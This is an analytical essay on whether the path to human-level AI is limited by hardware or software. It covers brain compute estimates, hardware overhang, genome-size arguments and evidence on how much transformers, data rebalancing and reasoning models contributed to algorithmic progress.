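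The philosopher Joseph Carlsmith (2020) worked through this estimate in *How Much Computational Power Does It Take to Match the Human Brain?* after consulting more than 30 experts. The brain has $10^{14}$ to $10^{15}$ synapses, each carrying 0.1 to 1 spikes a second, so spikes cross synapses $10^{13}$ to $10^{15}$ times a second. At 1 to 100 FLOP per crossing, the total is $10^{13}$ to $10^{17}$ FLOP per second. Carlsmith thinks it more likely than not that $10^{15}$ FLOP per second is enough to perform tasks as well as the brain, "given the right software". He gives less than a 10% chance that more than $10^{21}$ is needed.

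That upper figure comes partly from physics. Erasing one bit of information at body temperature takes at least $3\times10^{-21}$ joules. The brain runs on about 20 watts, so it can't erase more than about $7\times10^{21}$ bits a second. If every useful operation erases at least one bit, the same limit applies to its operations per second. Carlsmith doesn't consider the argument conclusive, but several of the experts he consulted were confident in it.

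Later work has hardly narrowed the range. *Estimating the Scale of Digital Minds* (2026) adopts Carlsmith's $10^{15}$. *The Cognitive Kardashev Scale* (2026) uses $10^{16}$ and notes that published figures run from $10^{15}$ to $10^{17}$, because nobody has settled what should count as computation in a brain. Including the signals that combine in a neuron's branches before it fires, and the slower effects of brain chemistry, raises the figure by orders of magnitude.

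Besides calculation, simulating a brain requires a lot of memory. Eugene Izhikevich, who ran a large brain simulation, did not have the 10,000 terabytes needed to store every synapse's strength, so his program had to regenerate the simulated brain's anatomy at every time step.

### What a lifetime of learning would cost

Thirty years is about $10^9$ seconds, so at $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, a person's brain has used about $10^{24}$ FLOP by age thirty for everything they have learned or done. Ajeya Cotra, a researcher who used brain estimates to forecast AI, arrived at the same figure. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) compares it with AI training runs.

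Epoch AI, a research group that tracks computing trends, estimates that training xAI's Grok 4, the largest known run, took about $5\times10^{26}$ FLOP, or 500 human lifetimes' worth. Small developers can afford one lifetime's worth. In 2025, a commenter on Byrnes's *Foom & Doom 1* priced $3\times10^{23}$ FLOP at about $200,000 and expected the price to fall to about $30,000 within five years. The table applies the 2025 price to different estimates of the brain.

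| Brain's speed (FLOP per second) | Thirty years (FLOP) | Lifetimes in Grok 4's training | Price of one lifetime |
|---|---|---|---|
| $10^{13}$ | $10^{22}$ | 50,000 | $7,000 |
| $10^{15}$ | $10^{24}$ | 500 | $670,000 |
| $10^{17}$ | $10^{26}$ | 5 | $67 million |
| $10^{21}$ | $10^{30}$ | 0.0005 | $670 billion |

Hardware would be a clear obstacle only if the last row were right. If the brain's computing power falls anywhere in the range Carlsmith finds plausible, developers have already used more compute on a single system than a human brain uses in a lifetime. That system still doesn't learn on the job as a person does, which is fairly good evidence that something other than computing power is missing.

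The $670,000 figure is the cost of running the brain's learning procedure once, assuming the programmer already knows the procedure and can run it as efficiently as neurons do. It doesn't include the cost of finding the procedure, so it doesn't show that $670,000 would buy a human-level machine.

The brain also balances compute and data very differently from an LLM. According to *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, if the best balance for LLMs applied to brains, a brain would need about 10,000 times more data than a person gets in a lifetime. So either the brain is much too large for the amount of data it gets, or it learns by different rules than an LLM does.

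The neuroscientist and AI researcher Beren Millidge (2022), in *The scale of the brain vs machine learning*, leans toward the view that brains and artificial networks follow different rules. He points out that larger-brained animals evolved larger visual cortices, although a monkey's eyes take in about as much as a person's. That would be surprising if a shortage of data made the extra neurons nearly useless. He also notes that people and animals choose what to look at and try next, so they probably get better data than a network that reads random web pages. If so, part of the brain's advantage comes from its experience, which a better learning algorithm might not supply.

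### Hardware overhang

If software is the obstacle, chips keep improving and accumulating while researchers look for the right idea. Shulman and Sandberg (2010) examined the consequences in *Implications of a software-limited singularity*. They were responding to forecasters such as the roboticist Hans Moravec, who argued that once computers as powerful as a brain became cheap, human-level software would follow within about two decades.

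In *Why early singularities are softer* (2010), Sandberg contrasts hardware and software bottlenecks. If hardware is the bottleneck, the first human-level AI will need about the largest computer its builders can afford, so they won't be able to run many copies, and further growth will have to wait for more chips. If software is the bottleneck, computers will be powerful enough long before anyone finds the algorithm. Once someone does, existing machines can immediately run many copies, or faster and larger versions. This surplus computing power is called a hardware overhang. It grows as the search goes on, so Sandberg found it hard to argue coherently for a late but smooth AI transition.

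In 2010 he thought software might well be the bottleneck. Hardware had improved a billionfold since 1970, and twenty times as many people worked in computer science, but machines had not become smarter at anything like that rate. Perhaps insights have to come one after another, so that 10,000 researchers can't do in a year what 1,000 do in ten. This evidence looks weaker now. Much of the progress in LLMs came from using more compute, so hardware must have been holding AI back in 2010, at least for this approach.

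The potential overhang is nonetheless very large. Jaeho Lee (2025) estimated in *Today's largest data center can do more than 20 GPT-4-scale training runs* that the site could complete that many each month. Training GPT-4 took about $2\times10^{25}$ FLOP, so twenty runs a month come to about $1.5\times10^{20}$ FLOP per second. That could run 150,000 human-speed minds if each needs $10^{15}$ FLOP per second, or 1,500 if each needs $10^{17}$. Lee expects a Microsoft site in Wisconsin to be able to complete more than 225 such training runs a month by the end of 2027.

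Much of the world's AI hardware is also outside the best-known labs. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute* estimates that OpenAI, Anthropic, xAI and the AI labs at Google and Meta together probably used less than half of the world's AI compute at the end of 2025.

An inefficient first version would use up much of the overhang. A reply to Byrnes's essay describes a hypothetical early system that needs a thousand times the compute of a human lifetime to match top experts. Training it would take $10^{27}$ FLOP, twice as much as Grok 4's training, and would occupy Lee's data center for two and a half months. If running it also took a thousand times as much compute, the data center could run 150 copies instead of 150,000.

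AI Impacts' *Likelihood of discontinuous progress around the development of AGI* (2018) objects more generally that idle or reassignable chips can magnify a leap in AI but can't create one. Anyone can copy a new audio player onto millions of computers, but nothing dramatic happens because each copy replaces a player that was only slightly worse. The overhang therefore matters only if the new algorithm is much better than what those chips were running before.

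### Byrnes's argument from the brain

Byrnes thinks it would be much better. He uses the brain to argue that the missing software is both powerful and fairly simple. He starts with the cortex, the brain's folded outer layer, which has about 100 million repeating units, each with roughly six layers of cells. He regards the whole sheet as one more or less uniform learning algorithm that starts out random and learns vision, language and planning from experience.

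His next premise is that the design of the entire brain has to fit in the genome, which is small. He adds that little evolution separates people from chimpanzees, so the last step to human thought can't have involved much new design. Finally, he says that people with this one design invented farming, science and rockets, although nothing on the African savannah had prepared their ancestors for them.

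Byrnes concludes that a compact, general learning algorithm exists and that LLMs don't have it. His premises mainly support the first claim. To support the second, he needs to show that the brain's algorithm differs from an LLM's in some way that matters. He points out that neuroscientists have dozens of conflicting theories about what each layer of the cortex does, and that the simulations built on them are toy models. If any of the theories were correct and complete, a programmer could use it to build a machine that sees, talks and runs companies.

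A better argument for his view comes from deaf children in Nicaragua who had no grammatical language to learn from and created their own. An LLM trained without any grammatical sentences would not start producing them. So children must bring something to language besides the ability to copy it, although the example doesn't show whether this is a general learning algorithm or a specific talent for grammar.

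### Could one gaming card be enough?

Byrnes guesses that a human-level AI could run at human speed on a single gaming graphics card, and that the same card could also train it from scratch. His *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* (2023) gives most of his reasoning for the first guess. He starts with Carlsmith's method but uses low-end values for both inputs, at most $10^{14}$ spike crossings a second and one FLOP for each. The result, $10^{14}$ FLOP per second, is close to the $8.3\times10^{13}$ he gives for an RTX 4090, a high-end card from 2022.

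He then argues that the true requirement is far lower, because a programmer who understands an algorithm doesn't have to imitate the hardware it came from. A laptop can multiply two numbers directly far faster than it can simulate every transistor in a pocket calculator multiplying them. He also cites the Super Nintendo, a 1990 game console with a processor that ran at about 3 megahertz. Imitating it perfectly strained a 3,000-megahertz computer, but good-enough imitations had run on 25-megahertz machines. For the brain, he allows a saving of perhaps a factor of 100, and says he is giving that figure without justification.

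His guess about training depends heavily on that factor. It cuts the computation needed for thirty years of learning from $10^{23}$ to $10^{21}$ FLOP, and the time on one card from 38 years to about four and a half months. In practice, Byrnes expects researchers to use something like ten data-center chips, which would still be cheap and very hard for a government to track.

Memory may be the tighter limit. An RTX 4090 graphics card holds 24 gigabytes, so storing one byte for each of the brain's 100 trillion synapses would take about 4,000 cards. Byrnes thinks most of this data would be redundant and that a brain learns at most 100 billion bits of incompressible information. That is 12.5 gigabytes, which would fit on one card, but nobody knows how to compress a brain's knowledge that far and keep it usable.

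A commenter on *Thoughts on hardware / compute requirements for AGI* objects that the card reaches its top speed only when it multiplies large, full grids of numbers. A typical synapse in the brain carries at most about one spike a second, so nearly all synapses are idle at any moment. A program that imitated this would spend most of its time fetching scattered numbers from memory.

Byrnes gave 75% odds in 2023 that one such card was enough to run a human-level AI. At about the same time, 108 forecasters on the prediction site Metaculus estimated how much computing speed an AI would need to pass a set of human-parity tests, five years after the first AI passes them. Their median estimate was $3\times10^{17}$ FLOP per second, roughly 3,600 times the card's speed. The tests are easier than Byrnes's standard, a machine that can do science like the mathematician John von Neumann, but he suspects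 the forecasters were imagining a scaled-up LLM. One card could be enough, but that would require nearly every uncertain number to fall at the favorable end of its range. The broader claim that brain-like learning would fit in an ordinary data center is much more likely to be true.

### Has machine learning already found what the cortex does?

The premise that the cortex is uniform has decent support. *The Cerebral Cortex* points out that the circuitry is similar across areas, so it's natural to assume the computations are too. In people born blind, parts of the cortex that normally handle vision process touch and language instead.

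But the leading theory of what this circuit does, predictive coding, is awkward for Byrnes because it holds that the cortex learns by predicting its own input, which is broadly how LLMs learn. A team led by Kevin Nejad at the University of Oxford built a model in which the layers of the cortex carry out self-supervised learning, the family of methods that includes next-word prediction. The model makes testable predictions, but it doesn't establish that real cortex works this way.

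Millidge goes further. A critic of Byrnes quotes him as writing that machine learning models "have basically cracked many of the secrets of the cortex". His 2022 essay offers some numerical support for the idea. Counting each synapse as one weight and assuming 1,000 synapses per neuron, he estimates that the brain's two main language areas, which take up about 6% of the cortex, have the equivalent of 400 to 700 billion weights. PaLM, Google's large language model at the time, had 540 billion, and he judged that it used language about as well as people do, better at some tasks and worse at others. If a synapse is roughly equivalent to a weight, the brain's learning method and PaLM's may be equally effective for networks of the same size.

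The match is much worse for hearing. The same method puts the auditory cortex at 700 billion to a trillion weights, but OpenAI's Whisper, with only 1.2 billion, transcribes speech nearly as well as a person. The comparison may not be fair, because people do more with their hearing than transcribe speech, but the language comparison has the same weakness. Millidge also expects his figures to be off by a factor of ten or even a hundred.

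Millidge estimates that the whole brain has 10 to 30 trillion weights. He saw no fundamental obstacle to building an equivalent, though he thought it would probably require methods that learn more from less data. Leading models now have about 5 trillion weights, by Patel's estimate in the previous section. Their skill at mathematics and programming fits Millidge's view well, but the view is harder to square with their failure to keep learning after training, because making networks larger has not fixed that.

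The same critic also argues from the recent history of AI. Researchers have built several alternatives to the transformer, including RWKV, xLSTM and Mamba, which perform about as well but not clearly better. If very different designs perform about equally, perhaps design matters little and performance depends mostly on scale. Another commenter replies that these designs might share a limit because they all learn from the same text, with the same objective and the same way of adjusting weights. Their results are good evidence about the effect of replacing one part of this approach, but weak evidence about a learner that replaces all of it.

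### Is the missing part outside the cortex?

The cortex works with other parts of the brain. Millidge estimates that the brain has about 86 billion neurons, 70 billion of them in the cerebellum, a separate structure at the back. He describes the brain as 10 to 15 large, specialized learning systems surrounded by a thin layer of built-in circuitry. That layer sets goals, directs attention and determines what counts as a reward.

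The neuroscientist Adam Marblestone thinks this layer may be what AI lacks. In an interview that StationLM's *Dwarkesh Podcast* summarizes, he divides the brain into a learning subsystem, mainly the cortex, and an older "steering subsystem" beneath it. In its first stage of training, an LLM has one simple goal, to predict the next token. Marblestone suggests that evolution gave the brain many specialized goals, which vary by area and stage of development. For instance, newborns tend to look at faces. A crude built-in detector could be enough to cause this, and it would give the cortex thousands of hours of practice at reading the expressions of the people who matter most to the child.

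If Marblestone is right, the breakthrough might be a set of training goals instead of a new learning algorithm. A commenter who has modeled the basal ganglia, a structure below the cortex that helps select actions, draws a similar conclusion. They think the cortex does roughly the same kind of thing as a transformer, so human-level AI will probably look like an LLM with some extra parts.

Byrnes replies that the other parts of the brain are either irrelevant to LLMs or already familiar to the people who build them. AI researchers know about temporal-difference learning and feedback loops, for example, and use them where they help. This is a reasonable answer for general mechanisms, but it doesn't answer Marblestone's point, because the specific rewards that evolution produced are still mostly unknown. Finding them could mean cataloging hundreds of small circuits, which would be more like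 gradual research than a single insight.

### How simple is a design that fits in a genome?

The human genome has about 3 billion base pairs at two bits each, or about 750 megabytes. The brain has at least 100 trillion synapses, so even if the whole genome described the brain, it would have one bit for every 17,000 synapses. The genome can't contain a wiring diagram, so it must mainly pass on a procedure for learning.

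This result is solid, but it doesn't mean the procedure is simple. As plain text, 750 megabytes would fill more than a thousand long books, while a programmer can write the core of a transformer in a few hundred lines. Most of the genome has nothing to do with learning, but a small fraction of it would still be enough to specify a very complicated design. One of Byrnes's critics suggests that the design could easily contain twenty separate innovations, each hard to find, so researchers might build a mediocre AI from the first few and then need years to find the rest.

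The genome also relies on machinery it doesn't fully describe. It can do nothing without a living cell to read it, and a growing brain depends on how proteins fold and how cells move and stick together. The genome resembles a short script that calls a huge library of existing code. A programmer who wanted the same result on a chip might have to write some of that library.

But I don't think this objection weakens Byrnes's argument much. Liver cells and mice use most of the same machinery, so it is unlikely to explain human thought. A programmer also only needs to copy the learning procedure that the finished brain uses, not grow a brain.

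Evolution's search for the design is a bigger problem. Suppose our ancestors have had 10,000 breeding adults in each generation since they split from those of chimpanzees about 6 million years ago. At 25 years per generation, that is 2.4 billion lifetimes. If each took $10^{24}$ FLOP, the search took the equivalent of $2.4\times10^{33}$ FLOP, or about five million Grok 4 training runs. The "little evolution" between chimpanzees and people was small only compared with the rest of evolution, and it started from a brain that had taken hundreds of millions of years to develop.

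Researchers should need far less than that. Natural selection gets very little information from each lifetime, mainly how many children survived, and much of that depends on disease and luck. An engineer can test one component in an afternoon and understand why it failed. Even so, the calculation shows that a short design can still take an enormous amount of trial and error to find.

How evolution works also bears on whether the design could arrive suddenly. Evolution keeps a change only if it helps right away, or at least does no harm. One commenter infers that the brain must consist of many improvements that were each useful alone, so engineers who rediscover them should also see steady gains. Another disagrees, arguing that inventors developed the steam engine in many small steps, but someone who copies a modern one piece by piece may have nothing that runs until the last piece is in place.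 Neuroscientists who copy the brain might also have nothing that works until the end, because its parts have adapted to one another.

### What the chimpanzee comparison shows

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a research group that warns about the dangers of advanced AI, uses chimpanzees to argue specifically for sudden jumps. It makes this argument in *Will AI cross critical thresholds and take off?*, an If Anyone Builds It web page that accompanies a book by two MIRI leaders. Human and chimpanzee brains have the same main parts, and humans have no extra "engineering" module that explains the moon landings. The most obvious difference is that our brains are three or four times larger. They grew gradually, but at some point small increases led to an enormous difference in what our species could do. MIRI compares this to a nuclear pile passing its critical point, and thinks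 AI will probably cross a similar threshold.

Anatomy gives the argument some support. Millidge reports that the human brain has about as many neurons as one would expect in a primate brain of its size. Whales and elephants have larger brains, but their neurons are bigger and less densely packed. So humans seem to have a scaled-up primate brain rather than a fundamentally new one.

But if size makes the difference, the comparison is evidence for scaling and against a missing algorithm. MIRI also notes that GPT-2 had about 1.5 billion weights and that an unofficial estimate for GPT-4, released four years later, is 1.8 trillion. That is a 1,200-fold increase, or more than six triplings. The models became far more capable, but no single tripling produced a jump like the one that a similar increase in brain size seems to have produced in our ancestors. The threshold might still lie ahead, and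 MIRI says nobody knows where it is. It also acknowledges that whatever pushed humans past it, such as language, might do nothing similar for AI, which had human language to learn from the start.

AI Impacts, a group that studies the history and future of technology, explains the gap differently. Evolution selected for surviving and raising offspring in the short term, not for physics or engineering, and it isn't clear that early humans were dramatically better than other apes at surviving and raising offspring. The huge difference appears only on tasks that evolution never selected for. AI developers work directly on mathematics and programming, so they should see steady improvement rather than the accidental leap that evolution produced. On this view, a chimpanzee-sized brain designed for science might be only somewhat worse at it than ours.

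Chess shows how much it can matter what a mind is designed to do. Byrnes quotes the AI researcher Paul Christiano as saying that a machine with a brain much smaller than an insect's can play chess far better than any person. Byrnes did a rough check and found this plausible, since a honeybee has about a billion synapses and a network with fewer than 50 million weights can play at that level. Christiano thinks a mind no smarter than a crow could conceivably beat humans at science if it were designed for science.

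AI Impacts also doubts that individual intelligence explains human success. No single person invented farming or physics. People with modern brains lived for hundreds of thousands of years without either, then developed both over many generations by sharing what they learned. If language and culture made most of the difference, the advance came from groups, and a single clever machine wouldn't necessarily repeat it. This also weakens Byrnes's last premise, because "one brain design invented rockets" leaves out the libraries, schools and workshops that the brains needed. It doesn't refute the premise entirely, since chimpanzees also live in groups but can't learn physics even with schooling.

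### What the brain leaves open

The human brain shows that a physical system can learn nearly any intellectual job from a few decades of experience, on 20 watts. Anyone who believes that this must take a larger data center than the world can build has to explain why the brain needs so much less. But the brain doesn't show how to build such a machine or how long that will take. Birds likewise showed that heavier-than-air flight was possible, and they flew for about 150 million years before people built an airplane. Watching them didn't tell people how long the invention would take or that it would use propellers.

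How easily people could find the algorithm is much less certain. In 2025, Byrnes compared the search to the Riemann hypothesis, which mathematicians had been trying to prove since 1859 and which remained unsolved despite a million-dollar prize. He also mentions the theory of cause and effect in statistics, which confused researchers for decades until Judea Pearl and others found a simple framework. Both examples support his claim that capable people can miss a valuable idea for a long time, so they give no assurance that people are close to finding this algorithm.

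It is also uncertain how well the brain's algorithm would run on a chip. Chips are much faster than neurons, but neurons keep memory and calculation in the same place, while a graphics card has to move numbers back and forth between memory and processor. The algorithm might run better on a chip than in the brain, or much worse. Carlsmith's estimates don't resolve this, because they assume that the computer has enough memory and can move data quickly enough.

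Byrnes's best-supported conclusion is that much more efficient learning is possible on existing hardware. The evidence that this learning depends on one simple idea is considerably weaker, because a design that fits in 750 megabytes could have one essential part or several hundred.

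## Has AI software advanced in jumps or in small steps?

Nobody yet knows how many essential parts the brain's learning procedure has. The question is easier to answer for LLMs, because engineers wrote the training software and can remove parts to see what happens. Researchers have used such experiments and records of past models to study whether AI software improved through a few large ideas or many small ones. If the field has already advanced through one or two big ideas, it could plausibly do so again.

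### Measuring an improvement

Researchers express the value of a new method as a compute-equivalent gain, which is how many times as much compute the old method needs to match the new one. If an LLM built the old way needs $10^{22}$ FLOP to reach a certain prediction penalty and one built the new way needs $2\times10^{21}$, the compute-equivalent gain is fivefold.

The gain may depend on the size of the training run. If the new method still cuts the compute needed by a factor of five in runs a thousand times larger, its benefit is scale-independent; if the factor has grown to fifty, the method is a scale-dependent innovation. In *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI*, Gundlach, Fogelson and colleagues (2025) write the gain as a function $f(C)$, where the old method with compute $C$ performs as well as the new one with compute $C/f(C)$. This measure fails if the old method stops improving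 with more compute, because no amount would let it match the new one.

### The earlier picture of steady progress

Until late 2025, the standard estimate came from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues (2024), in *Algorithmic progress in language models*. They gathered results for 231 language models from 2012 to 2023 and fitted a version of the Chinchilla formula in which every weight and every token becomes more useful each year:

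$$L=\frac{A}{N^{\alpha}}e^{-a(Y-Y_0)}+\frac{B}{D^{\beta}}e^{-b(Y-Y_0)}$$

Here $Y$ is the year of the model, $Y_0$ is a reference year, and $a$ and $b$ are the rates of improvement. In the best fit, the compute needed for a given performance halved about every eight months, with a 95% range of roughly 5 to 14 months. That rate implies a gain of about 22,000-fold from 2014 to 2023, although later writers often quote the figure for 2012 to 2023. Ho and colleagues called this a naive extrapolation and noted that they did not directly observe even a 10,000-fold gain in their data. Compute grew about a millionfold over the same period, so it contributed more than algorithms did.

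The formula assumes this progress was smooth, so it would have produced a yearly rate even if the field had made all its progress on a single day in 2017. Ho and colleagues also tried a version with a one-time gain from the transformer, which they estimated at 7.2-fold, with a range of 3.3 to 46. At their overall rate, that is a little less than two years of progress. But they also cite an earlier comparison in which a transformer matched a 2014 translation system with 61 times less compute, so the transformer's advantage evidently varied a lot with how people measured it.

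### Taking the transformer apart

Gundlach and colleagues tested the inventions directly. They first published their results in November 2025 and revised them a year later. They began with ablation experiments on a small transformer with 3.6 million weights, in which they removed or reversed one component at a time and measured the loss in efficiency.

Most of the components made little difference to efficiency. A newer activation function, the rule that each artificial unit applies to its input, raised it 1.17-fold. A better way to represent the order of the tokens raised it 1.44-fold. Moving the normalization step, which keeps the numbers inside the network from getting too large or small, raised it 1.87-fold. Adam, a popular method for adjusting the weights, was 1.67 times as efficient as a simpler method. Different schedules for the size of those adjustments changed efficiency by less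 than 5%.

These gains also overlap. When the team reversed four of the post-2017 improvements together, efficiency fell by a factor of only 1.33, compared with the 3.55 they would have expected from multiplying the separate results. Gundlach and colleagues compare this to putting a Model T engine in a modern car, where it would perform worse than in a Model T because the other parts don't suit it. So estimates that multiply separately measured gains can be much too high.

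They then compared the transformer with its predecessor, the long short-term memory network, or LSTM. An LSTM reads text one token at a time and must fit everything it will need later into a running summary of fixed size. The team trained networks of both kinds at many sizes, up to 29 million weights for the transformer and about 20 million for the LSTM. The final experiments took three days on eight GPUs. For each design, they fitted a curve of the form

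$$L-1.9=A\,C^{-\alpha}$$

where 1.9 is their estimate of the lowest possible penalty. The exponent $\alpha$ came out at 0.093 for the modern transformer and 0.067 for the LSTM. To match a transformer trained with compute $C$, an LSTM therefore needs compute proportional to $C^{0.093/0.067}$, or about $C^{1.39}$. Its disadvantage grows as $C^{0.39}$, which is about 2.4-fold for every tenfold increase in the transformer's compute.

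The modern transformer was 7.9 times as efficient as the LSTM at about $10^{15}$ FLOP and 29 times as efficient at about $10^{17}$ FLOP. Extrapolating the curves to the leading training runs of 2017 gives a factor of 77. By contrast, a 2017-style transformer improved with compute almost as fast as a modern one, with an exponent of 0.089, and the later refinements made it only slightly more efficient.

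### Where the 3,360-fold gain came from

Gundlach and colleagues found one other large scale-dependent gain, which came from correcting a mistake. In 2020, OpenAI researchers led by Jared Kaplan recommended spending most additional compute on larger networks. DeepMind's Chinchilla study showed in 2022 that the amount of data should grow about as fast as the network. With 100 times more compute, Kaplan's rule makes the network 29 times larger and the data only 3.5 times larger. The Chinchilla formula makes the network about 8 times larger and the data about 12 times larger.

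The mistake wasted almost no compute at first. According to the formula that Gundlach and colleagues derived, the two rules are about equally efficient at $10^{19}$ FLOP, but the Chinchilla rule is 3.4 times as efficient at $10^{22}$ and about 7 times as efficient at $10^{23}$. People found the error around the time it began to waste a lot of compute.

The revised paper estimates a total gain of 3,360-fold from 2012 to 2023:

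| Change | Gain by 2023 | Logarithm (base 10) | Share of progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| LSTMs to transformers | 352-fold | 2.55 | 72% |
| Rebalancing data and network size | 3.7-fold | 0.57 | 16% |
| Everything else tested or estimated | 2.6-fold | 0.41 | 12% |
| Total | 3,360-fold | 3.53 | 100% |

The shares are calculated with logarithms because the gains multiply. Three successive doublings give an eightfold gain, and each doubling should get a third of the credit, as it does on a logarithmic scale. On this scale, the move to transformers and the rebalancing together account for $(2.55+0.57)/3.53$, or 88%, of the progress.

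The remaining 2.6-fold includes the refinements from the ablation experiments and mixture-of-experts, a design in which each token passes through only a few of a network's many sub-networks. Gundlach and colleagues didn't test mixture-of-experts but took a twofold gain from other people's results. Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms*, published in August 2026, cites two later papers that estimated gains of 7-fold at $10^{22}$ FLOP and 20-fold at $10^{20}$, and in both the gain grew with compute. If those estimates are right, even more of the progress depended on scale.

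### How far to trust the reconstruction

The 3,360-fold figure relies heavily on extrapolation. The largest test networks were thousands of times smaller than leading models, and the figure holds only if the curves continue in the same way across about five more powers of ten in compute. Over that range, a small change in slope makes a large difference. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in either direction, keeping the measured results at $10^{16}$ FLOP fixed, the total gain ranged from 485-fold to 35,860-fold. The first version of their paper had estimated the gain at 6,930-fold.

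The comparison may also have been unfair to the LSTM. Researchers spent years learning how to make transformers larger, but almost nobody did the same for LSTMs after 2017, so better settings might have narrowed the gap. The experiments measured only how well the networks predict text and left out improvements in data.

Gundlach and colleagues' conclusion about where the gains came from is more reliable than their estimate of the total, because the transformer and the rebalancing accounted for most of the progress in every variation they tried. Josephson (2025), in *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, reached a similar result with a different method. His team added three widely useful improvements to a small copy of GPT-2 and measured a combined gain of about 3.5-fold, compared with published estimates of 10- to 50-fold for the transformer at large scale. But his team tested only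 one size of network, so he relied on other people's work to judge how gains depend on scale.

### Why the measured rate depends on the starting point

If a company trains the same mixture-of-experts transformer every year and changes only the amount of compute, which grows 4.2-fold a year, its gain over an ordinary transformer is always twofold. By that measure, the rate of algorithmic progress is zero. But the gain over an LSTM grows by more than 60% a year, and this measurement is also correct, even though nobody at the company has had a new idea since the first year.

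A rapid rate of "algorithmic progress" can therefore come from increases in computing power. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) puts the overall rate from Ho and colleagues at 0.99 a year on a natural-logarithm scale, or 2.7-fold a year. Using the first version of Gundlach's results, it puts the part that doesn't depend on scale at only 0.09, or about 9% a year.

Another way to separate the two is to estimate what the gain would have been if compute had stopped growing. Forethought did this using the first version's larger numbers. From 2017 to 2025, the gain was 21,400-fold with compute growing as it actually did, but only 155-fold with compute held at $10^{18}$ FLOP. Most of the 155-fold gain also came from the transformer.

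### Better data

A model's training data can improve as well as its design, and most estimates count both as algorithmic progress. An experiment published in September 2026 tried to separate the two. The researchers took one publicly documented recipe for building a transformer from each of several years between 2019 and 2025, along with public collections of training text from the same period. They trained models on different combinations of recipe and text, using up to $10^{19}$ FLOP, and scored them on ten fairly easy benchmarks. Over the whole period, better data raised efficiency 12-fold and better recipes raised it 3.7-fold.

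As in the ablation experiments, these gains don't simply multiply. Changing both data and recipe raised efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over six years, whereas multiplying the separate gains of 12-fold and 3.7-fold would give about 44-fold. All the recipes were transformers, so the experiment didn't test the move from LSTMs. The result fits well with the finding that later changes to the transformer added little.

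Data quality may matter less for the largest models. A small network can learn only a limited amount, so its builders have to choose its text carefully, but a large one can learn from good text even when it is mixed with a lot of bad text. Forethought cites a paper that found that filtering data helps less as compute grows and eventually makes the model worse. The experiment also didn't cover the examples that AI companies buy from human experts or generate with other models, which may be their most valuable data.

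A small model called nanochat gives a rough check on all these figures. It matches GPT-2's score on a set of reasoning and knowledge tests and costs $73 to train. GPT-2 cost about $43,000 in 2019, so the cost fell 600-fold in seven years. Byrnes, in *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* (2026), suggests that this could combine a factor of 6 from cheaper hardware, 8 from better data, 5 from better learning algorithms and 2.5 from software tuned to the chips. He chose these factors to multiply to exactly 600, but they show that even a very large fall in cost doesn't require a large algorithmic breakthrough.

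### How fast is progress overall?

Anson Ho, who led the 2024 study, later reviewed the evidence on the pace of software progress for Epoch AI and found it weak. The published ranges run from 1.1-fold to 300-fold a year. His best guess is about tenfold a year, including gains from training done after a model learns to predict text, and he gives an 80% chance that the true figure is between twofold and 50-fold.

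Some of the uncertainty comes from having very few models to compare. OpenAI released GPT-5 about a month after Grok 4, with similar performance and roughly a fifth of the training compute. Extrapolating from that month alone would give a rate of $5^{12}$, or 244 million-fold a year. A less obvious error is that Ho's 2024 formula assumed all developers had equally good software at any given time. They didn't, and correcting for this could make the estimated rate much lower.

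The highest estimates of software progress mostly describe how fast models trained with less compute catch up to existing abilities. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* tracks the models that reach each level of ability with the least training compute. A small model can reach a level quickly by learning from a larger model's answers, and the usual estimates don't count the compute used to train the larger model. Learning this way reduces the compute needed to reproduce existing abilities, but it doesn't by itself produce new ones.

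At the frontier, compute has mattered more than software. Mertens, Fischl-Lanzoni and Thompson (2026), in *Is there "Secret Sauce" in Large Language Model Development?*, compared 809 LLMs released between October 2022 and March 2025 on a difficult multiple-choice test. Improvements shared across the field were worth a 7.5-fold increase in compute over the period, or roughly threefold a year, while the compute used to train the top-scoring model grew nearly 5,000-fold. They attribute 80% to 90% of the best models' performance to compute. Their data end before most of the growth in training on tasks with checkable answers, so the balance may have changed since.

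### The case for many small steps

Genewein and colleagues still hold the older view that efficiency gains are "largely due to many incremental changes that stack up", which they contrast with a small number of breakthroughs like the transformer. The 2023 paper they cite for this predates Gundlach's experiments, but other evidence also supports the older view.

In image recognition, the compute needed to match AlexNet fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, through several generations of the same basic kind of network. Recent LLMs also contain many new parts. *I believe open data pretty strongly contradicts your claims*, a reply to Byrnes, lists many of them and credits one, a newer method for adjusting the weights called Muon, with a twofold gain. Byrnes allows for about a tenfold gain in core learning algorithms since 2018, beyond the transformer and the rebalancing.

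Compute-equivalent gain also misses much of what engineers do. The original transformer needed so much memory for long texts that chips would have been idle nearly all the time. A series of modifications fixed this, but a test on short texts may show no gain from them. Other changes keep a training run from failing halfway through or let thousands of chips work together. Without this work, nobody could have trained a transformer large enough to benefit from its steeper curve. The transformer may account for 72% of the measured gain, but part of that gain depended on many smaller inventions.

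Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic, describes a mixture that fits both views. He says leading companies often find improvements of about 1.2-fold, sometimes 2-fold, and occasionally 10-fold. It takes nearly thirteen 1.2-fold improvements, multiplied together, to equal one tenfold improvement. A few large improvements could therefore account for most of a field's progress even if a researcher in it saw only small ones for an entire career.

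### Reasoning models

OpenAI's o1, introduced in 2024, was the first reasoning model, an LLM trained to write out a long chain of thought before answering. In August 2025, Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* estimated how much extra training compute would have produced the same improvement. Ho and his co-author Arden Berg plotted how the scores of ordinary GPT models rose with training compute, then used the trend to estimate how much compute an ordinary model would need to match o1. On a test of difficult science questions, o1's likely predecessor, GPT-4o, would have needed about nine times more. Across several tests and models, the gain was equivalent to about a tenfold increase in compute, with estimates ranging from 1 to 100 times.

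About half the gain came from the new training and half from longer thinking when the model answers. The two effects multiply, so each accounts for a roughly threefold gain. The training probably added less than 20% to the compute used, but longer thinking takes extra compute every time someone uses the model. One Anthropic model wrote 10 to 20 times as much text with extended thinking turned on.

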